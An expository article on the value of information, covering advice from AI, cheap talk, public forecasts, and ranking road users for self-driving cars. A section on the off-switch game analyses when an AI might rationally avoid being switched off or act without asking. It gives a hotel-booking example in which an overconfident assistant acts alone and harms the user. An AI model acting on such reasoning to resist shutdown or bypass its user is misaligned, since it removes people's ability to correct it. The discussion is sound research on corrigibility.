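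People made poor use of the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the weight people gave to the AI by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, had given the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice more. Seeing the AI's probability also reduced people's effort by around a tenth, but this had little effect on their accuracy.

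The researchers then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its probabilities in the same way. With web access, the model alone gets 86.4% of the statements right. The best arrangement would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise overall accuracy only to 86.7%. The comparison may understate the model's accuracy, because in 12 of 20 sampled cases counted as its errors, the database's label was wrong or ambiguous.

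### Senders with aims of their own

So far, the sender has wanted the receiver to decide well. If the hidden car's driver doesn't want anyone to merge in front of him, he will announce that he is cutting in whether or not he is. A merging driver who understands this will ignore the message, so it no longer adds the 0.04.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when the two sides disagree only partly. Suppose a car needs between 0 and 10 hours of repairs, with every length equally likely, and only the mechanic knows how many. The owner wants to approve exactly the right number, and her loss is the square of the error. The mechanic wants her to approve one hour more than the car needs.

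Exact reports can't last, because if the owner believed them, the mechanic would add an hour to each. She would learn to subtract an hour, he would then add two, and so on. But he can still credibly tell her whether the job is "minor" (under 3 hours) or "major". She approves the average for each group, which is 1.5 hours for minor jobs and 6.5 for major ones. A mechanic with a 3-hour job wants 4 hours approved, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so he is indifferent between the two reports. He prefers "minor" for a shorter job and "major" for a longer one, so he has no reason to lie.

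The owner's expected loss is 8.33 with no message, 3.08 with the two-word vocabulary, and 0 with the truth. The message is worth 5.25, or 63% of Xu's limit. The more the two sides' interests differ, the fewer categories they can use. If the mechanic wanted only 12 extra minutes, they could use up to five, but if he wanted 2.5 hours or more, the owner would have to ignore him.

The mechanic loses from this too. His expected loss, measured from the number of hours he would like, is 4.08, but it would be 1 if he could commit to telling the truth. A garage that publishes its diagnostic readings may do so for its own benefit as well as its customers'.

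### When public information leaves everyone worse off

Even a true message from an honest source can do harm when several people hear it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971).

Suppose two farmers live on opposite sides of a valley. Every year a storm destroys one farmer's crop, and the other farmer earns 100. Each is equally likely to lose his crop. Both dislike risk, and we can measure each farmer's satisfaction by the square root of his income. If each keeps what he earns, his expected satisfaction is $0.5\times\sqrt{100}=5$. If they agree beforehand to split the income equally, each is sure of 50 and has a satisfaction of $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$.

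Now suppose that a perfectly accurate storm forecast appears before they sign the agreement. The farmer who will be spared refuses to share, and the other can't change his mind. The forecast saves no crops and prevents the farmers from insuring each other, so each farmer's expected satisfaction, calculated before the forecast is known, falls back to 5.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that an agent has the same options after looking as before. If only one farmer heard the forecast and the other suspected nothing, the first could sign in the years when his crop would fail and decline in the others. His expected satisfaction would rise to 8.54, while his neighbor's would fall to 3.54. Each farmer might pay for a private forecast, even though both would pay to prevent a public one. A public forecast might leave both better off if they had already signed, or if it allowed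 them to save part of the crop.

Competitors may also choose to learn less than they could. *Signal Structure and Strategic Information Acquisition* (Brinkman, Wellman and Page, 2014) analyzes an auction of drilling rights in which each of two companies has time to investigate either the oil or the gas. Together they would learn more by investigating different resources, but that can lower their profits. If the land is valuable only when it has both resources, and each investigation is right 70% of the time, each company expects a profit of 3.6% of the land's highest possible value when both investigate the same resource, and only 3.0% when they investigate different ones. Brinkman and colleagues conclude that in such games the value of information isn't a reliable guide to what an agent should find out.

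### When a program should leave the decision to a person

In the examples above, the sender knows a fact about the world. A person can also have information about her own wishes, which an AI working for her may know only roughly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this to explain why a program might let people switch it off.

The program is considering an action that has a utility of $U$ for the person, but it is unsure what $U$ is. It can act at once, it can switch itself off for a utility of 0, or it can propose the action and let her decide. If she knows her own wishes and acts on them, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the program off when it is negative. The program's expected gain from asking, compared with the better of its other two options, is

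$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\}.$$

Asking lets the program avoid a bad action it would otherwise have taken, or take a good action it would otherwise have missed by switching itself off. The gain can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the program thinks the action could be either good or bad. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, this is the theorem that free information can't have negative value.

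The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the game with an assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18. Asking is therefore worth 8 more than booking at once, which is also Xu's value of communication when Alice's wishes are the unobserved state.

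The gain shrinks as the program becomes more certain. If it puts the utility between −10 and 90, booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and asking first has one of 40.5. A program that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and it has a reason to prevent interference if it calculates that the person might choose badly. People would sometimes want it to prevent interference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

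In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that the result depends on assumptions that a real AI may not meet. The AI must value information, but agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or use a set of probabilities sometimes decline it. The AI must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation, so an AI will at best approximate it, and any chance of updating incorrectly makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. Finally, the AI must understand the person's answer.

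That last assumption matters most when the assistant is confident. Suppose the assistant mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, with probability $e$. When it thinks the utility lies between −40 and 60, asking has an expected utility of $18-26e$, which is better than booking at once unless it misunderstands more than about 31% of answers. When it thinks the range is −10 to 90, asking has an expected utility of $40.5-41e$, and booking at once is better if it misunderstands more than about 1.2% of answers.

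*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops another assumption, that the person knows everything the AI does. It shows that an AI with private information sometimes does best to avoid being switched off, even when it serves a perfectly rational person. For instance, if an assistant knew that Alice's usual hotel had flooded but couldn't tell her, it might do better to book the expensive one than to ask her.

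In both cases the program may be right to act alone, provided its beliefs are correct. But suppose the assistant misunderstands 2% of answers and believes that Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90, when the true range is −40 to 60. It calculates an expected utility of 40 for booking at once and 39.7 for asking first, so it books without asking. Under the true probabilities, asking has an expected utility of 17.5 and booking only 10, so the assistant's overconfidence reduces Alice's expected utility by 7.5.

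## Which agents and sensors to attend to first

A self-driving car in city traffic may detect 30 other road users and have too little computing power to study them all before it has to act. Xu extends the values of perception and prediction to this case. Each road user has an observable state, such as its position, and an unobserved one, such as what it will do next. The car's loss can depend on all of these states.

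### The same road user, seen first or last

Let $R(S)$ be the car's risk if it observes the road users in the set $S$ and correctly uses what it sees to predict everything else. Xu gives two ways to value road user $i$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{value if seen first} &= R(\varnothing) - R(\{i\})\\
\text{value if seen last} &= R(\text{all except } i) - R(\text{all})
\end{aligned}$$

By Good's theorem, neither value can be negative, because the car uses the true probabilities. But the two can be far apart.

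Suppose a driver wants to turn left onto a two-way road. Each direction is clear half of the time, independently of the other. Turning has loss −1 if both are clear and 5 if either isn't, and waiting has loss 0. If she checks only the left and finds it clear, something is still coming from the right half of the time, so she waits, as she would have without looking. Checking only the left is therefore worth nothing. If she has already checked the right, checking the left is worth 0.25, because she can then turn in the quarter of cases where both directions are clear.

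Now suppose the only traffic is a pair of motorcyclists who always ride side by side, and they are coming half the time. Seeing either one is enough for her to decide, so the one she sees first is worth 0.5 and the other adds nothing.

| | Value of each if seen first | Value of each if seen last | Value of seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic from the left and right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two motorcyclists riding together | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

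In each case, the value of seeing both differs from the sum of the separate values. As Xu points out, how much a road user matters depends on which others the car has already taken into account.

### A rule that looks one step ahead

Xu's rule for the order is to start with the road user that has the highest value if seen first. At each later step, the car adds the one that lowers its risk most, given those it has already chosen:

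$$i_k = \arg\min_{i}\; R(\{i_1,\dots,i_{k-1},i\})$$

As with Xu's other values, an engineer can work out this order in advance. If the car has already seen some road users, it can update the distribution and rank the rest the same way.

The resulting order, which Xu calls the best, gives the best choice if there is time for only one observation, but it can fail badly if there is time for two. Gottwald and Braun's two fair coins again provide an example, where $Y$ is whether they show different faces. An agent guesses $Y$ and loses 1 if it is wrong. It can look at either coin or ask a witness whose report about $Y$ is right 60% of the time.

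| What the agent observes | Chance of error | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 |
| One coin | 50% | 0 |
| The witness | 40% | 0.1 |
| The witness and one coin | 40% | 0.1 |
| Both coins | 0% | 0.5 |

The rule picks the witness first, because one coin alone is useless. After that, neither coin helps, so the two observations save 0.1, when observing both coins would have saved 0.5. If the witness were right only 51% of the time, the rule would save 0.01. Measuring value in bits leads to the same choice, since the witness provides 0.03 bits about $Y$ and a single coin provides none.

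Even when the rule is used to order all three observations, its choice is best only if the agent is likely to run out of time early. If the agent is equally likely to have to act after one, two or three observations, Xu's order saves 0.23 on average, while starting with the two coins saves 0.33.

Comparing pairs of observations would solve this example. But 30 road users form 435 pairs and 142,506 groups of five, so comparing larger groups soon becomes impractical.

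### Diminishing returns

The coins cause trouble because the second is worth more than the first. The rule is much safer when observations have *diminishing returns*, or *submodularity*, like the costs of the village's delivery van. If $F(S)$ is the benefit of observing the set $S$, this means that adding an observation $i$ to a small set $A$ always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

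$$F(A\cup\{i\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(B\cup\{i\})-F(B)$$

In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2012) use a theorem by George Nemhauser and colleagues. The theorem guarantees that the step-by-step rule achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible benefit if extra observations never hurt and have diminishing returns.

To see why, suppose that the best set of $L$ observations has benefit $V$. At any step, adding that set to what the rule has already chosen would bring the benefit to at least $V$. With diminishing returns, the set can't add more than the total its members would add individually. At least one member must therefore close at least $1/L$ of the gap between the current benefit and $V$, and the rule picks an observation that does at least as well. After $L$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/L)^L$ of $V$, which is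 25% for two observations and never more than $1/e$, about 37%, for any number. With the coins and the witness, the rule got only 20% of the best possible benefit, compared with the 75% or more that diminishing returns would have guaranteed.

Krause and Guestrin also prove that no fast method can guarantee a fraction larger than $1-1/e$ unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

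Information gain, measured in bits, has diminishing returns if the sensors' readings are independent of each other given the quantities of interest. Thermometers with unrelated errors meet this condition, but the coins don't, because anyone who knows that the coins differ can work out one coin's result from the other's.

Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the loss observations save may not have diminishing returns, even when the information they provide, measured in bits, does. An agent may need several observations before it has enough evidence to change its action. For example, suppose a surgeon gains 1 by operating on a patient who is ill and loses 4 by operating on one who is healthy, so she operates only if the chance of illness is above 80%. Half of her patients are ill, and she has two independent tests, each right 75% of the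 time. One positive result raises the chance of illness to 75%, which is too low for her to operate, but a second raises it to 90%.

| | Value of one test | Further value of the second |
|---|---|---|
| In bits | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| In loss saved | 0 | 0.16 |

An engineer who ranks sensors by bits of information may therefore have a guarantee about the information gained but none about the loss. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) describes methods that maximize a stand-in for the value of information, chosen for its diminishing returns. One stand-in groups the possible states by the decision they call for and scores a test by how many pairs of states from different groups it rules out. By that measure, looking at one coin counts as progress even though it doesn't yet reduce the loss.

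### How hard the best choice is to compute

Calculating the value of a set of observations can take too long, because the value is an average over every possible combination of results, and thirty yes-or-no tests have more than a billion combinations. Krause and Guestrin prove that this calculation is *#P-complete*, even in a simple model where the tests are independent given the state. That makes it as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method. An agent can still estimate the value from a random sample of results, with a small absolute error.

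Choosing the best set is harder still. The agent has to search through the possible sets, and checking each one may require a count of this kind. Krause and Guestrin prove that even in some models where ordinary prediction is fast, the problem is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class that experts believe to be much harder than NP.

A fast exact method does exist for *chains*, such as a day of hourly temperatures in which each temperature depends directly only on those of the hours next to it. Once a sensor has measured the temperature at noon, the morning provides no further information about the afternoon, so the problem splits into two smaller ones. With two sensors whose readings depend on each other, the problem no longer splits this way and is again NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete.

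Krause and Guestrin's experiments suggest that the step-by-step rule is often good enough. When they chose the hours at which to read temperature sensors in a laboratory, the exact method reduced uncertainty by only several percent more than simpler rules. With many readings a day, the step-by-step rule chose almost the same hours as the exact method. The difference was larger when they used experts' answers to locate the ends of certain regions of DNA. With six questions, the exact method led to 25% fewer classification errors.

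In a third test, they controlled a building's lights with three sensors. The problem was too hard to solve exactly, so they improved one sensor's schedule at a time. One reading per sensor each day worked almost as well as ten, and they estimate that the batteries could last three times as long without much loss of comfort.

### How driving systems rank other road users

A self-driving car has a fraction of a second to decide what to examine closely. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (2019) describes a system that ranks road users by their effect on the car's decisions, so that the car can spend more computing time on the important ones. The car uses this time to recognize and track each road user and predict its movements before planning its own path.

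Other projects used human judgment. For the Rank2Tell dataset, five people identified and ranked the road users that could influence the car in 116 video clips of intersections, according to *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023). *doScenes* (2024) notes that the annotations cover only selected moments in each clip. Rank2Tell tests how well a system agrees with people.

Xu proposes using calculated values as training labels instead. An engineer who knows the losses and the joint distribution could calculate each road user's value, then train a program to estimate it in situations where those probabilities are unknown. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this.

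The closest work is *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026), which simulated 10,000 scenes at a T-shaped intersection. For each vehicle, the driving software planned one path on an empty road and another with only that vehicle present. The average distance between the two paths was the vehicle's label. A program trained on these labels predicted distances between 0 and 10.4 meters with a typical error of 0.5 meters.

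Earlier methods, including the one in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (2023), removed a vehicle from the full scene to see whether the car's path would change. Lusvarghi and colleagues point out that this fails when two approaching cars each block a left turn. Removing either one leaves the other in the way, so neither appears to matter. Adding each car separately to an empty road shows that both matter.

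But adding one car at a time can miss combinations too. A car in the next lane may not affect the driver when the road is otherwise empty, but it can prevent the driver from overtaking a slow truck. Neither method is enough by itself, and the two resemble Xu's values for a road user seen first and seen last.

Xu's proposal also differs in that the program removes a car and plans as if it didn't exist, whereas a driver who doesn't look at a car still allows for the chance that it is there. Another difference is that Xu's proposal measures the change of path rather than the reduction in loss. In the lane change, seeing the truck's brake lights makes the driver move left, so the truck would score as highly relevant, although seeing it makes her less safe.

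The same problem arises if the driving program responds to the wrong things. *What Do They See?* (2026) examined which objects most influenced a driving model in 210 scenes. The most influential object was a car in 37% of scenes and a person in 23%, but in one scene it was a tennis racket. Removing an object made the model more accurate in 49.3% of cases. Another program trained on labels based on influence would learn to respond to the same distractions.

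*RDAR* avoids part of this problem by learning from reward which road users a driving program can ignore. *RiskWorld* (2026) tests a selection by hiding everything else from a planner. When the danger was an obstacle, its selections preserved more of what the planner needed than those of other automatic methods. When road users reacted to each other, hiding the rest could still change the planned path.

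A method that needs less computation is to take the ranking directly from the driving program. Many such programs use *attention*, a set of weights that control how strongly each input affects the output. *Importance is in your attention* (Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues, 2022) reported that these weights could rank road users by their effect on the car's plan.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested whether attention identifies relevant objects by removing each object from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and measuring the change in planned speed and path. On straight roads with one lane in each direction, attention identified 98% of the relevant objects when there was only one. In scenes with two relevant objects, it found about 48% of them. It also raised many false alarms. Even at a strict setting, only about a quarter of the objects it picked out on those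 straight roads affected the plan, and about half of those it picked out at intersections did.

The program tended to attend to the vehicle directly ahead, perhaps because it had learned from an expert driver program that sets its speed by that vehicle. In one scene it focused on a car leaving the intersection and missed another that was crossing its path. These figures depend on judging a vehicle's relevance by the effect of removing it, a standard Lusvarghi and Gozalvez criticized in earlier work. If two cars each blocked the way, the test would have counted neither as relevant, because removing either one would have left the other in the way.

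### Watching others for what they know

Another agent can be worth watching even if it never gets in the way, because its actions may reveal what it has found out. In a simulation of this effect, agents search for food on a 25-by-25 grid. Each sees only two cells in every direction and makes the move it expects will most reduce its entropy about the food's location. An agent on its own takes 76 turns on average to find the food, while one that moves at random takes about 450.

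Seeing another searcher make one move provides about 0.1 bits of information about the food's location, ten times as much as looking at a single cell. If the agents also apply Bayes' rule to the moves of any others they see, the average search takes 65 turns with ten agents and 49 turns with 95 agents. An ideal search by a solitary agent would take about 58 turns. The agents don't compete for the food or block each other, so the whole benefit comes from information. Agents that find the food disappear from view, so the others can't locate it by looking for an agent that has stopped to eat.

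With more than about 100 agents, the search slows down again. One possible reason is that each agent interprets the others' moves as if they were searching alone, although they are also watching each other. A misleading move can then influence several agents, and others may mistake their moves for independent evidence. Another possible reason is that an agent seeing others come from all sides may conclude that there is no food nearby and move at random.

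### Measuring the value in a running agent

A car's records show what happened after it looked at a truck, but not what would have happened if it hadn't looked. They can show that the observation changed the car's action without showing whether the change helped. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use computers or robots, therefore argues that estimating the value of information requires paired trials with and without the observation, replay from the same point, or a simulator that has been checked against reality.

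Replaying from the same point can save many trials. Suppose the umbrella man wants to confirm, with a standard error of 1, that the forecast is worth 7 a day. If he uses the forecast on some days and ignores it on others, he needs about 3,400 days of each, because much of the difference between days comes from the weather. If he could live each day twice, once with the forecast and once without, he would need about 1,300 days.

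A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can work out what he would have lost without an observation, and he doesn't need to live the day twice to do it, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. An engineer testing a car can't do this so easily, because other drivers react to what the car does. A computer agent can sometimes return to a saved state and continue without the observation, but a robot that has dropped a glass can't. Much of the testing for robots and cars therefore has to be done in simulators, where errors in how simulated drivers react make the measured value wrong.

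The calculation also takes time. The driving software that Lusvarghi and colleagues used needs about 160 milliseconds to plan a new path. Doing this once for each of 30 road users would take 4.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 67 meters. Their trained program takes 0.9 milliseconds per road user, or 27 milliseconds for all 30, because the slow calculations took place before the drive. It is fast enough to produce about one map a second of where a relevant vehicle could be, which the car could use to aim its best sensors.

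Sometimes a quick check shows that ranking isn't worthwhile. In the lane change, for example, perfect information is worth only 0.04 per occasion, so a ranking program can't be worthwhile if running it loses more than that. Ranking is also unnecessary if the car can observe everything before it has to act.
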